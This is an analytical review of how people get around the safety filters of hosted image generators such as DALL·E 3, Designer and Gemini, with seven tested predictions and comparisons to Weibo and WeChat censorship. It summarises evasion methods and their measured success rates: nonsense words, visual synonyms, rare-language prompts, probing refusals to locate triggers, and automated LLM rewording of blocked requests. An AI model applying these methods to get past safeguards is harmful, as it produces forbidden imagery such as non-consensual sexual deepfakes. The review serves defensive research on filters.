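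Zhang and colleagues note that a morph only has to escape decoding during the time a censor has to make a decision, which used to be seconds or minutes. A language model can now do a lot of decoding in that time. This shortens the life of the codes it can decode but doesn't affect the others, which may matter more.

In the earlier model of turnover, people had a working substitute about 87% of the time when moderators missed one substitute in ten for two weeks. Suppose a language model catches the other nine immediately. The average survival time falls from 39 hours to 33.6. If people still need 6 hours to find each new substitute, they have a working one about 85% of the time (33.6/39.6). To bring that down to 50%, the operator would have to find the tenth substitute within 60 hours.

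## What changes when the audience is an image model?

A prompt has to work on a model rather than be understood by other people. This makes some kinds of evasion much easier and others nearly useless, so findings from Weibo or Instagram may not apply to image generators.

The table compares a social network with an image generator that a company hosts on its own computers.

| | Social network | Hosted image generator | Who benefits |
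|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to understand the wording | Other people | A model | Evader |
| Private codes | Work if two people agree on them | Fail unless the model can work them out | Operator |
| Feedback | Can take days if the site hides posts | Usually takes seconds | Evader |
| Another attempt | A person usually writes it | Software can write it | Evader |
| Leaving | Costs people their audience | Costs little if a downloadable model is good enough | Evader |
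| Records | Mostly finished posts | Every attempt, including the failures | Operator |
| Checking the result | Impossible, since it is in the reader's mind | Possible before delivery | Operator |
| Being too strict | Interrupts other people's conversations | Mainly affects the person refused | Operator |

### What gets easier for the evader

A coded word takes time to spread among people, but a prompt can work on an image model the first time someone tries it. The prompt can also be long, clumsy and used only once. Weibo seems to have banned coded words when they became popular, but the operator of an image generator can't wait for a wording to become popular if each person uses a different one.

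The model decodes a description using associations it has learned from a huge number of captioned pictures, so it may connect the description with an image that few human readers would think of.

However, the model can't decode a private code. If two friends agree that "nice curtains" means "not tasty", they will understand each other, but an image generator will draw curtains. A user could explain the code to the chatbot first, but then a filter could check the explanation. Otherwise, evaders have to rely on meanings the model has already learned, and a filter could in principle learn the same ones.

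Feedback also comes much faster from an image generator than from a site that hides posts without telling the writer. *When Guidance Becomes a Guard* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that five generators took between 2 and 62 seconds per picture on a single graphics card.

Quick refusals can reveal what a filter blocks even if they give no reason. In *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026), researchers who only wanted to run a question game sent requests containing 1,024 encyclopedia abstracts to the Chinese AI company Moonshot. Moonshot rejected the requests without indicating which passage was at fault, but the researchers located the individual triggers with 105 automated requests. *Disciplined Diffusion* (2026) warns of a similar weakness in image filters that score how close a prompt is to each banned concept, because repeated attempts can show where the threshold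 lies.

Some filters also give different answers to the same request, which a fixed blocklist never does. *What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?* (2025) used Google's Gemini to alter pictures in people's social media feeds and found that Gemini sometimes refused lawful material, such as medical images, but usually accepted it when the identical request was repeated. This inconsistency helps users who retry, but makes each refusal less informative.

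Automation reduces the time and effort needed to keep trying. In the earlier example, a person who spent two minutes on each attempt needed about 40 minutes on average to get past a filter that let 5% of attempts through. A program making an attempt every ten seconds would need a little over three minutes, and nobody would have to be there while it ran.

*Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation* (2026) tested automated rewording on a video generator. A language model reworded 366 requests that a text filter had blocked, up to eight times each, and got 154 of them (42.1%) past the filter. If every attempt had the same chance of success, that chance would be about 6.6%, since 1 − (1 − 0.066)⁸ ≈ 0.42. Some requests were probably much easier to get past the filter than others, so further attempts would have added less than this formula implies.

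The rewording also made the results milder. Without any other check, the reworded requests produced an average of about 15 frames of forbidden content, compared with 46 for the originals. The disguise seems to have removed some of the forbidden content, much as heavier disguise on social media loses a writer some readers.

Finally, image generators are easier to leave than Weibo, where users who move to another site lose their audience. Someone who only wants a picture just needs another generator. *Moderator* (2024) presents a way of editing image models to remove chosen content. The method was designed for a future in which people run the models on their own computers, where separate checks on prompts and pictures would be less effective. The generators that Li and colleagues tested already run on one high-end gaming card. Stricter filtering on a company's own service doesn't affect those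 models.

### What gets easier for the operator

The operator of a hosted generator can see a series of attempts. A carefully worded prompt may look innocent on its own, but less so if the same account has just had 14 similar ones refused. Social networks can keep records too, but they often have to judge a post without knowing how readers will interpret it. The generator's operator can check the picture to see how the model interpreted the prompt.

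OpenAI says it monitors ChatGPT Images 2.5 during and after use. It describes suspending accounts for repeated attempts at biological misuse but doesn't say whether it does the same for nudity or gore.

Limiting failed attempts per account can remove much of the advantage of automation. If each account is allowed five failures, a program is no more likely than a person to get past a filter, however fast it runs, unless it can use more accounts.

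Remembering earlier attempts can also hurt innocent users. *The Violation State* (2026) tested how a chatbot handled later requests in a conversation after it had refused an image request for breaking the rules. It refused 116 of 120 later image requests, including all 30 for a coffee cup, but none of 40 image requests in fresh conversations. Text requests still worked, so something specific to images had carried over. The experiment doesn't show whether the chatbot was deliberately designed to do this, and a user could avoid it by starting a new conversation. A record tied to the user's account would be harder to avoid, but a mistake in it would do more harm.

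The operator can also check the picture before anyone sees it. Instead of blocking a picture, a system can return a milder one. Pilipets and Geboers (2025), in *Synthetic imaginaries of “sensitive” AI*, gave GPT-4o 50 social media images about war, protest, pornography, art and memes, had it write a story about each, and used the stories to generate new pictures. Many stories needed changes before the system would illustrate them. The resulting pictures tended to emphasise light, mood and background, and to play down whatever was controversial. A softened picture gives an evader less useful feedback than a refusal, since it's hard to tell whether the filter, the rewriting or the image model softened it.

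A social network also has to keep its users talking. Deleting a post may interrupt a conversation among hundreds of people, while refusing a prompt mainly affects one person, so image generators have more room to be strict. In *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), a test of stereotypes in generated pictures, Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21.2% of requests. It failed all three times on a neutral prompt about a bartender who had just taken an order. Many of the prompts concerned race or religion, so the rate on ordinary requests is probably much lower. But OpenAI's GPT Image 2 returned no image for only 0.3% of requests, so a company can release a generator without being as strict as Google.

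### When the filter and the generator disagree

Many systems use one model to screen prompts and another to generate images. Because the two were trained on different examples, they may process the same phrase differently. The filter can then pass a phrase that produces an explicit image, or overblock by rejecting one that would have produced a harmless image. An evader needs to find only one explicit phrase that the filter passes, while the operator has to guard against all of them.

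*Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words* (Millière, 2022) gave an early demonstration. Generators such as DALL·E 2 split unfamiliar words into fragments and had learned to associate many fragments, often from several languages, with things in pictures. Millière combined fragments into words that looked like nonsense to readers but produced pictures of birds, butterflies and other harmless subjects. No blocklist could have contained these words because they were new.

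Some of the invented words contained no meaningful fragments and only looked like a certain type of name. Words resembling Latin species names, for example, produced pictures of living things. This second method gave much less control over the subject of the picture.

Some of the invented words also worked on DALL·E mini, a separate model with a different design, but others didn't. One word produced butterflies on DALL·E 2 and mushrooms on DALL·E mini, while another produced butterflies on both. The general approach therefore carried over better than the individual words.

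Millière showed sample pictures but didn't report success rates or test the words against a working filter for forbidden content. One proposed defence was to reject every word missing from a large multilingual dictionary, which would also reject many names and typing errors. Another was to check the generated picture. Current language-model filters could probably decode many of these words, since a person who knows the languages involved often can. But a filter and a generator can also interpret ordinary words differently.

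*AEIOU* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) argues that general-purpose text classifiers are easy to get round because their judgements only loosely match a particular generator's behaviour. One remedy is to filter on the generator's own embedding of the prompt, but across more than 35,000 prompts, the paper found considerable overlap between the embeddings of harmless and forbidden ones. A single embedding has to summarise the whole scene, so descriptions of a clothed woman on a beach and a nude woman on a beach can end up close together.

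Li and colleagues compared detectors that work at different stages. They set each detector's threshold so that the detector wrongly flagged 5% of a set of ordinary prompts, then measured how many unsafe prompts it caught on five generators.

| What the detector examines | Unsafe prompts caught |
|---|---|
| The text alone, using a stand-alone classifier from 2022 | 25% |
| The generator's embedding of the text (two detectors) | 40–43% |
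| The generator's internal activity as it starts to draw (Li and colleagues' detector) | 92–96% |

These generators build a picture gradually out of random noise. At each step, they calculate one result with the prompt and one without it, and use the difference to steer the picture. Li and colleagues measured a similar difference inside the model,

*D* = *H*(with prompt) − *H*(without prompt),

where *H* is the activity in one of its middle layers. They took this measurement at steps 5, 10 and 15 of 50 and gave the results to a simple classifier. Their detector therefore responds to what the prompt is doing to the picture, so it matters less how innocent the words look.

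The result doesn't depend entirely on the design of Li and colleagues' detector. Two earlier detectors that also examined the generator while it was running caught between 76% and 91%, although a third caught only 43% to 60%. On innocent prompts chosen to resemble prohibited ones, the text classifier wrongly flagged 38%, while Li and colleagues' detector wrongly flagged 5% to 8%. They had adapted their detector to that benchmark using 200 examples, which probably helped.

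The 25% figure is weak evidence of how a modern prompt filter would perform, because the classifier was four years old and researchers had designed many of the test prompts to defeat safeguards. The comparison is better evidence that the generator's internals contain a lot of information about the coming picture that the prompt text lacks. Using that information requires access to the internals, which companies have for their own generators but not for ones they rent.

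Newer generators could make the mismatch smaller or larger. OpenAI built image generation into GPT-4o itself and says the model can use all its knowledge when generating images. If an equally capable model checks the prompt, the two should interpret most phrases the same way. But if the company keeps an older, cheaper filter, the generator will be able to interpret more descriptions that the filter can't.

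Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that for some language models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell harmful prompts from innocent ones. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but take a set amount of computation to solve. A model with enough time can solve the puzzle and find a harmful request inside, but a faster filter can't distinguish the puzzle from an ordinary prompt.

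Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the models in their proof are contrived, and the result depends on standard but unproven assumptions in cryptography. The proof doesn't show that any existing image generator behaves this way, but it gives a reason to doubt that a small, fast filter can always supervise a much more capable model.

### Seven predictions

These predictions apply to hosted image generators and to people who are trying to get forbidden pictures from them.

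1. Blocklists will fail quickly to ordinary rewording. On Weibo, people were already calling a man "Beijing taxi driver" before the site censored his name, and prompts can use descriptions like this without waiting for readers to learn them. The prediction would be wrong if a fixed list still stopped most determined users months after its release, without help from other layers. A good score on old prompts wouldn't be enough. In *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, a keyword detector beat the other filters, but the researchers had built it for the same set of prompts.

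2. Longer blocklists will refuse too many innocent requests before they close the gap. This rests mainly on the estimate of what banning sound-alikes would have cost Weibo. It would count against the prediction if an operator kept adding words until evasion became rare, while wrongly refusing no more than, say, one innocent prompt in 1,000. The high refusal rate in *IMPLICIT-Bench* shows that overblocking happens, but it isn't direct support, since Google uses more than a list of words.

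3. Filters that detect meaning will push people away from altered spellings and towards description and context. In the Covid-19 experiment, code words hid false claims from GPT-4o-mini much better than misspellings did. If people respond to what works, misspellings should become less common after an operator replaces a blocklist with a language model. The prediction fails if the mix of methods stays the same, or if misspellings continue to work as well as descriptions.

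4. Filters will be weaker in languages and idioms that were rare in their training data. The censorship research offers only indirect support, such as the two small language models that coded Chinese reviews seem to have misled. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) gives a more direct reason, which is that moderation models learn from a limited set of labelled examples and may cover multilingual content incompletely. A fair test would have fluent speakers write equivalent requests in many languages. Equal miss rates would count against the prediction. The test would also have to check the pictures, because a generator may be just as bad at the language as the filter, in which case a missed prompt does little harm.

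5. Individual phrasings will stop working, while the general approaches behind them will last. Weibo purged one sarcastic name for China, but people could still make others by swapping characters. Updates to a generator may also break a phrasing by accident. Wang and colleagues point out that collections of harmful prompts can lose their effect as models change. Against this, "unalive" has lasted for years. The prediction would fail if old phrasings kept working through several updates, or if an operator found a way to stop a whole approach, such as visual synonyms.

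6. Casual users will give up, while a committed minority will keep trying or move elsewhere. After Instagram restricted eating-disorder hashtags, their use fell by about half, but a few variants outgrew the originals. In the *Moderator* study, 32 people tried to get harmless stand-ins for forbidden content, such as pictures of cats, from a model edited not to produce them. About 65% failed within 15 attempts, and the rest needed 8.3 times as many attempts as with the unedited model. They were volunteers with an extra dollar at stake, so the study says more about casual users than committed ones. The prediction would fail if a stricter filter left the number of people getting forbidden pictures unchanged, or if the committed users gave up as readily as everyone else.

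7. Checks on the picture will stay effective for longer than checks on words. A person can describe the same picture in countless ways, but nudity or gore still has to be visible in the result. Ball and colleagues accept that filtering outputs is easy when the harm itself is easy to recognise, so their proof about outputs concerns harder cases. The prediction would fail if people learned to get recognisable forbidden pictures past the picture check as quickly as they reword prompts. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* already provides some evidence on the other side, since its two text filters performed better than its two image filters. Picture checks can also be badly wrong about innocent images. In *On Synthetic Texture Datasets* (2024), one flagged up to 60% of generated textures as unsafe, and nearly every prompt containing "paisley" produced at least one flagged image. The researchers found nothing explicit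 in any of them.

The evidence for prediction 6 needs careful reading, because a drop in visible forbidden content doesn't mean that fewer people want to make it. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports two randomised trials on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours. In one, a filter removed 95% of users' views of offensive posts but had no significant effect on how many offensive posts or comments they wrote. The filter changed what users saw and didn't refuse their requests, so the trial doesn't directly test deterrence. A fair test would have to track what individual users do after a refusal, and the companies hold most of that data.

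Several of these are predictions only in a loose sense, because some of the evidence came first. By 2023, Millière had warned about blocklists and suggested checking pictures, and OpenAI had called prompt classifiers a weak point. It would therefore not be impressive if prediction 1 succeeded, or if picture checks caught things that prompt checks miss. Prediction 2 largely restates a trade-off researchers had already measured on Weibo and in image generators, and Millière had already shown part of prediction 5 with made-up words.

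Predictions 3, 4 and 6 are more likely to fail. Prediction 3 could fail if language models become as good at interpreting descriptions as they are at correcting spelling. Prediction 4 could fail because large models learn many languages at once and may transfer what they learn from one to another. Automation is the main threat to prediction 6, since casual users don't need much patience if a program makes the attempts for them. Prediction 7 is also open over the longer term, especially for pictures whose harm depends on who is shown or what viewers will believe.

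## Have prompt filters failed as predicted?

Three of the seven predictions concern text alone. Prediction 1 was that ordinary rewording would quickly defeat blocklists. Prediction 3 was that filters that detect meaning would push people from altered spellings towards description, and prediction 4 was that filters would be weaker in languages and idioms that were rare in their training data.

Counting refusals can easily misjudge all three, because a prompt that gets past a filter does no harm if the generator can't interpret it. Some of the most striking results look different once someone checks the images.

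### A political word list in an image generator

The most direct case of state censorship in image generation came in 2022, when the Chinese search company Baidu released a test version of its generator ERNIE-ViLG. The Decoder's *China's Baidu blocks political content for its image AI* reports that the generator produced no picture for "Tiananmen Square" in simplified or traditional characters. MIT Technology Review's *There’s no Tiananmen Square in the new Chinese image-making AI* describes a wider test, in which Baidu also blocked the names of Chinese leaders, the name of its own chief executive and the word "revolution".

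Baidu also blocked "climb walls", Chinese slang for getting around the country's internet controls. So its list already contained at least one coded phrase, much as Weibo banned coded words once they became popular. Baidu presumably refused requests for pictures of someone literally climbing a wall as well.

Some blocks applied only to combinations of words, so users could ask for "democracy" or "government" but not "democracy Middle East" or "British government". Blocking combinations should reduce overblocking, because people can still use each word by itself, but it still blocked a phrase as ordinary as "British government". From at least 12 September, the refusal message told users to adjust their text and try again. This helps an evader much more than Weibo's practice of hiding a post without telling its writer.

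Neither article measured how easily people could get around the list by rewording prompts. The ERNIE-ViLG case therefore shows that a company used a censor's method in an image generator, but not how well it worked.

Later research on political filtering in Chinese AI seems to have focused on other kinds of model. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) tested text models and found that those that refused most often were not the most resistant to rewording. Automated rewording got answers to the overwhelming majority of requests that Chinese-developed models had first refused in English. In Chinese, the models often deflected political questions, for example by directing users to official channels.

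*How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) describes a similar change in models that caption pictures. If Chinese image generators have also moved from refusing to reframing, a test that counts refusals would miss much of their censorship.

### From a word list to a language model

Villa, Mirza and Pöpper (2025), in *Exposing the Guardrails*, compared the filters of DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3 from the outside. They concluded that DALL·E 2 checked prompts against a blocklist and then applied a second filter, whose workings they could only guess at. They altered the spelling of 25 words and names that DALL·E 2 refused. The altered versions apparently all got past the blocklist, but the second filter stopped them.

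This is an unusually clean test of a blocklist in a commercial image generator, and the list failed completely. Users wouldn't have noticed, because they would have got a refusal either way.

DALL·E 3 uses a language model to rewrite prompts. Villa and colleagues measured its effect on 33 English prompts that were designed to produce forbidden pictures and that the system had accepted, using OpenAI's moderation tool to score their toxicity before and after rewriting. Rewriting cut the score by a median of 84% and an average of 64%. The average is lower because some prompts' scores fell much less than others.

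A lower score doesn't necessarily mean a milder picture. In one example, the score fell by 98%, but the new prompt still described a malnourished child with visible fractures. The language model had reworded much the same scene in gentler terms, which is also how a visual synonym works.

The two systems also differed in which prompts they refused. Of 84 prompts in various languages, DALL·E 2 refused 26 and DALL·E 3 refused 29, with only 18 in common. DALL·E 3 refused 11 prompts that DALL·E 2 had accepted, but it also accepted 8 that DALL·E 2 had refused. Replacing a filter can therefore let through prompts that the old one blocked, even as it blocks others.

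Villa and colleagues also found that, in DALL·E 3, the language model that rewrites prompts interprets some sentences differently from the component that converts the rewritten prompt into an embedding for the image generator. A prompt can therefore comply with the rules as the language model interprets them and still produce a forbidden picture.

### Visual synonyms and Microsoft Designer

OpenAI released DALL·E 3 in October 2023 with several layers of filtering, partly because its testers had got past early versions with visual synonyms. The system card doesn't give a success rate for visual synonyms with or without these layers, so it can't show how much the layers helped.

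The Decoder's *Prompt transformation makes ChatGPT OpenAI's covert moderator for DALL-E 3* summarises two of OpenAI's tests on a related problem, pictures of public figures. Each test used 500 prompts. When the prompts named public figures, none produced a picture of one. When they only implied a public figure, for example by asking for a famous pop star, 0.7% did.

ChatGPT refused only 33.8% of the prompts that implied a public figure. The image system blocked another 29.0%, and nearly all the rest produced pictures without a famous person in them. The test counted a picture of any famous person as a failure, so it provides little evidence about users who want one particular celebrity and keep trying.

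In January 2024, sexual images of Taylor Swift spread widely on X (formerly Twitter). 404 Media's *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift* traced them to the forum 4chan and a channel on the messaging app Telegram, where people were using Microsoft's image tool Designer to make such pictures of celebrities. Designer ran on DALL·E 3, according to VentureBeat's *Microsoft adds new restrictions to Designer AI*.

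Microsoft said it couldn't confirm that Designer had made the images on X, according to DT Next's *Microsoft introduces more protections to AI tool that created Taylor Swift deepfakes*. The company still added protections, including stronger prompt filtering (SiliconANGLE, 2024), and warned that people who repeatedly broke its rules could lose access.

The changes seem to have worked at first. B&T's *X-Rated AI-Generated Taylor Swift Images Force Microsoft, X Into Changes* quotes users complaining that requests for several celebrities now produced generic women. These users had been evading the filter and had no reason to make Microsoft look good, so their complaints are fairly good evidence. They don't show how long the fix lasted or how many users moved to another tool.

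OpenAI's tests had found no failures for named public figures, but within about three months people were reportedly using the same image model, through Designer, to make sexual pictures of celebrities. Designer may have used different filters from ChatGPT. The episode shows that determined users could get past the filters, but not how hard it was, because nobody has published how many attempts failed.

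### Does description work better than misspelling?

In *Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters*, Mustafa, Ye and colleagues (2026) found that simple rewording succeeded in 49% to 74% of attempts on Gemini, Sora, Grok and Qwen, depending on the system and the kind of rewording. They counted an attempt as successful if the image got past the filters and showed restricted content, as judged by automatic checkers and inspection.

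*Multimodal Pragmatic Jailbreak on Text-to-image Models* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2025) found that nine generators, including DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3, combined a harmless scene and harmless written words into an unsafe picture in about 7% to 69% of cases. GPT-4o judged the pictures and agreed with human labels on 74% of a sample.

Both studies measured what the generators produced, so their figures aren't failure rates for prompt filters. But the studies show that a prompt can produce a forbidden image without containing an obviously forbidden word.

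Adding words without changing the content seems to work much less well. In *Unsafe Synthetic Image Generation*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Pladet (2024) took 474 English sexual prompts that DALL·E 3 had refused and surrounded the sexual content with innocent detail. DALL·E 3 then accepted 47 of them, but only four, less than 1% of the 474, produced pictures that showed any nudity.

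Mustafa and colleagues tested other systems two years later and judged success differently, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Still, one would expect this contrast if modern filters can detect explicit content in a long prompt but work less well on a prompt that describes something else.

Misspelling also seems to be a weak method against filters more sophisticated than a word list. In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) added random typing errors to harmful prompts and measured the share that three text filters still caught. That share fell by less than 7 percentage points in every comparison. The errors could fall anywhere in the prompt, though, and someone who misspelled only the forbidden words would probably evade the filters more often.

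These results support the reasoning behind prediction 3, but the prediction was about what people do, and testing it would require an operator's records.

Existing collections of prompts aren't a good substitute. *Going PLACES* (Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) describes 26,139 harmful results gathered from participants at universities in Ghana, Nigeria and India. The organisers had encouraged participants to write innocent-looking prompts, so the collection can't show which methods people would have chosen by themselves.

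### Why a missed prompt can be harmless

Pladet sent DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older downloadable model, 500 sexual and 500 violent prompts in English and the same numbers in Dutch. The table shows the share each system blocked.

| Prompts | System | English | Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | DALL·E 3 | 95% | 94% |
| Sexual | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 58% | 11% |
| Violent | DALL·E 3 | 45% | 66% |
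| Violent | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0% | 0% |

Stable Diffusion's results for sexual prompts are probably weaker evidence for prediction 4 than they look. As Liu and colleagues note, its original filter checks the generated picture, not the prompt. The model also seems to have had trouble interpreting Dutch. Of the pictures that passed the filter, 97.5% of those from Dutch prompts showed no nudity, compared with 76% of those from English prompts.

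Pladet counted 50 delivered pictures with some nudity from the 500 English prompts and 11 from the 500 Dutch prompts. The filter blocked fewer Dutch requests, probably because the model had drawn fewer pictures that would trigger it.

DALL·E 3 translates Dutch prompts into English before rewriting them, which may explain why it blocked sexual prompts equally well in both languages. It blocked more of the violent prompts in Dutch, but Pladet still put 28 of the Dutch pictures in the most violent category, compared with 31 of the English ones.

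Pladet's scores for the text itself are better evidence for prediction 4. Perspective, Google's toxicity detector, gave the violent prompts a median score of 0.19 in English but only 0.04 in Dutch. After DALL·E 3 translated and rewrote the Dutch prompts, their median rose to 0.14, even though rewriting lowered the English median. Perspective therefore probably missed much of the violence in the Dutch text.

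An image generator that can't understand a language gives its operator some accidental protection against unsafe prompts in that language, which a better generator removes. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* tested this with Chinese translations of prompts for unsafe pictures.

*When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) reports that two diffusion models, which build pictures out of random noise, produced nothing unsafe from these prompts. Their pictures were damaged or unrelated to the request. Five newer generators based on language models could interpret Chinese, which put them at greater risk of producing unsafe pictures. An operator that upgrades its generator but keeps its old filter could therefore make its service less safe for prompts in Chinese.

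### Rarer languages and dialects

Dutch and Chinese have plenty of text online. Villa and colleagues tested a much wider range of languages, sending 3,402 prompts in 27 languages to DALL·E 3. It accepted 26% of the English prompts (33 of 126) but about half of all the prompts. It generally accepted a larger share in languages with few web pages, although the share varied a lot among those languages.

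The researchers also used an image classifier to check the pictures. Prompts in two of the rarer languages produced more than 2.3 and 1.4 times as many harmful pictures as prompts in English, so the higher acceptance rates there weren't just due to the generator misinterpreting the prompts. Translation may even have made the problem worse, because a language model that follows its safety rules less reliably in a rare language can still turn the request into English that the image generator handles well.

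Developers may not notice such gaps because they have few non-English prompts to test with. *A Systematic Review of Open Datasets Used in Text-to-Image (T2I) Gen AI* (2025) found that 98.4% of the prompts in the safety datasets it reviewed were in English.

English also has different varieties, and Kim and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to rewrite 4,616 standard American English prompts in five others. The table shows three of them, with the measure that changed most clearly for each filter.

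| Filter and measure | Standard American | African American | Chicano | Jamaican |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-T, innocent prompts wrongly flagged | 15.6% | 32.4% | 43.8% | 8.0% |
| LatentGuard, harmful prompts caught | 37.3% | 52.4% | 45.2% | 41.7% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool, harmful prompts caught | 30.0% | 26.9% | 28.2% | 25.4% |

Only OpenAI's tool became consistently weaker, and only slightly. NSFW-T, an open-source text classifier, flagged almost three times as many innocent prompts in Chicano English as in standard English. Unfamiliar language can therefore lead to overblocking, which prediction 4 didn't include, as well as missed requests.

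Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced pictures with similar harm scores whichever language variety the prompt used, so the pictures don't justify the extra refusals. However, because no native speakers wrote or checked the prompts, the prompts may exaggerate some features of real speech and leave out others.

In the same study, encouragingly, OpenAI's tool caught harmful prompts at similar rates in English (30.0%), standard German (31.9%) and standard Arabic (27.7%). It caught fewer in Bavarian (24.1%) and Egyptian Arabic (25.2%). Large models may therefore transfer what they learn fairly well between major languages, but less well to regional varieties.

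Kim and colleagues also retrained NSFW-T's underlying model with different mixtures of examples. When all the examples were in standard American English, the rate of wrong flags in the other varieties differed from the rate in standard American English by an average of 11.5 percentage points. When the other varieties made up 1% of the examples, the difference was about 0.1 points. This is direct evidence that rarity in the training data causes the problem, and it suggests that adding a small share of examples could fix it. But the test prompts came from the same source as the training prompts, so the improvement might be smaller on prompts written by real people.

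### Mixing languages

Many people in Ghana, Nigeria and India mix English with local languages in everyday speech, and some of the participants in *Going PLACES* wrote prompts this way. Rastogi and colleagues ran the mixed prompts through two text filters, ShieldGemma and Perspective, then translated the non-English parts into English and ran the prompts again. ShieldGemma had missed about 39% of the prompts it flagged after translation, and Perspective had missed about 25%.

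The filters also flagged some prompts only in their mixed-language form, which makes these figures less alarming. Mixing languages changed which prompts the filters caught much more than how many they caught. Overall, ShieldGemma flagged 4.9% of the mixed prompts and 5.5% of the translations, while Perspective flagged 20.6% of the mixed prompts and 20.9% of the translations.

Some of those changes may have little to do with language. A prompt that scores close to the threshold can cross it after any small change in wording. To separate the effect of language from that of rewording, the researchers would have needed to reword the English translations and count how many crossed the threshold.

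Better translation also can't help if the operator has no rule against the picture. Some participants in Nigeria flagged a picture of a cat's eye as harmful because cats are associated with witchcraft there. Others in the study objected to pictures that broke religious rules about food or worship. A filter for nudity and gore would allow such pictures even if every word of the prompt were translated correctly, and people may reasonably disagree about whether it should.

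### Verdicts on the three predictions

**Prediction 1, on blocklists, is borne out.** Rewording and respelling defeat lists, and OpenAI's testers had found visual synonyms before DALL·E 3 went on sale. Whether lists fail "quickly", as predicted, is less certain because no operator has published month-by-month results. The prediction also matters less than it might because, as DALL·E 2 shows, other filters can stop what a list misses.

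**Prediction 3, about users moving from altered spellings to descriptions, is untested.** Descriptions seem to work better against modern filters, but users may not know that. TikTok creators kept using coded words that the platform apparently allowed, so people don't always choose their methods based on what works.

**Prediction 4, on languages, is partly supported.** DALL·E 3 produced more harmful pictures from prompts in some rare languages, and Kim and colleagues traced one filter's problem with dialects to its training data. But unfamiliar language sometimes made filters stricter, and the gap between major languages can be small. Nobody has run the full test with fluent speakers.

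## How much do checks on the picture add?

Checking the picture itself avoids having to predict from the prompt what it will look like. Chinese platforms were filtering pictures well before the public had image generators, because people posted banned photographs and put banned text into images. The best-documented case is WeChat, Tencent's chat app, which has more than a billion users.

### How WeChat recognises a banned picture

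Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, used an account registered abroad to post images to WeChat Moments, a feed similar to a Facebook timeline. A minute later, it checked whether an account registered in mainland China could see them. Citizen Lab's *(Can’t) Picture This* (2018) reports that WeChat recognised banned images in two ways, by looking for forbidden combinations of keywords in any text in the image and by comparing the image with a list of banned pictures.

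WeChat used a separate keyword list for images. Of 876 keyword combinations that it blocked in typed group chats, it blocked only 309 in images on Moments. So people could avoid most of the blocks by putting their text in a picture, even though the software could read the words.

To find out how the second method worked, the researchers flipped 15 banned pictures left to right, and all 15 got through. All 15 also got through when turned on their sides. A person would still recognise the dissident Liu Xiaobo in a mirrored portrait, so the software was evidently comparing each picture's layout with those of known pictures, without identifying what the picture showed.

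Tencent sold other companies access to a tool that identified what pictures showed. The tool scored a photograph of knives as 98% likely to show knives, and the mirrored version as 99%. But WeChat doesn't seem to have used it on Moments, where Tencent's own sample pictures of things like weapons and bloody scenes all stayed up.

Citizen Lab suggests that a list might suit a censor better than a classifier because Chinese content rules are vague and keep changing. It would be hard to train a classifier to recognise whatever might anger the government. With a list, Tencent can ban a particular photograph as soon as an official asks, without anyone having to define what is wrong with it.

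Matching can also be fast enough for chat, where messages have to arrive immediately. Both methods used on Moments were too slow for that. Citizen Lab's *(Can’t) Picture This 2* (2019) found that WeChat instead computed a short fingerprint of each image file sent in a chat and blocked the file if the fingerprint was on a list. It delivered files with unfamiliar fingerprints and analysed them afterwards. If a picture turned out to be banned, WeChat added its fingerprint to the list and blocked the same file when it was sent again seconds later.

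Even an invisible change to the file could give it a new fingerprint, which let the picture through once. The researchers also gave their own logo the same fingerprint as a banned photograph of Liu, and WeChat then blocked the logo.

Because of this design, Citizen Lab had wrongly concluded from earlier tests that WeChat filtered group chats less than Moments. It had sent many pictures only once and seen them arrive, but sending them had put them on the list. In repeated tests, WeChat blocked 109 of 111 banned pictures in group chats and 109 on Moments, but only 36 in one-to-one chats. WeChat was apparently stricter where a picture could reach more people.

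An image generator delivers each picture to one person, the situation in which WeChat was most lenient, but its operator doesn't know where the picture will go next. The operator also can't rely on matching pictures against a list, except for pictures that users upload, because a newly generated picture won't be on any list.

The operator is better placed than Tencent in two other respects. WeChat users could alter a picture before the filter examined it, while people using a hosted generator can influence the picture only through their requests. And since the generator already takes several seconds to draw, even a slow check adds little to the wait, so the operator can check every picture before the user sees it.

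### Scoring a picture that nobody has seen before

Because it can't match, a picture check for a generator has to score. The safety checker released with Stable Diffusion in 2022 is a simple early example. It converted the finished picture into an embedding *e* and compared this with a stored embedding *cᵢ* for each banned concept. It blocked the picture if

cos(*e*, *cᵢ*) > *tᵢ*

for any concept *i*, where *tᵢ* is that concept's threshold. The user then got a black rectangle.

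Suppose the stored embedding for nudity is (0, 1) and its threshold is 0.75. A nude at (0.3, 0.95) has a cosine similarity of about 0.95 to that embedding, so the checker blocks it. A marble statue at (0.7, 0.7) and a beach scene at (0.9, 0.4) have similarities of about 0.71 and 0.41, so both get through. If the operator lowers the threshold to 0.7 to catch more nudes, the checker also blocks the statue.

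The checker's stored concepts were mostly sexual, which fits Pladet's finding that Stable Diffusion 1.5 blocked none of the violent prompts in either language. People who ran the model on their own computers could turn the checker off. The checker was therefore better at shielding people from unwanted pictures than at stopping anyone determined to make them.

Newer systems can give a written rule and the picture to a model that handles both text and images. According to the security company Malwarebytes, OpenAI's documentation describes a reasoning model that checks each picture before the user sees it, in addition to the classifiers that check the prompt. Such a model should be better at telling a wound in a first-aid diagram from gore, and the operator can change a written rule without training a new classifier.

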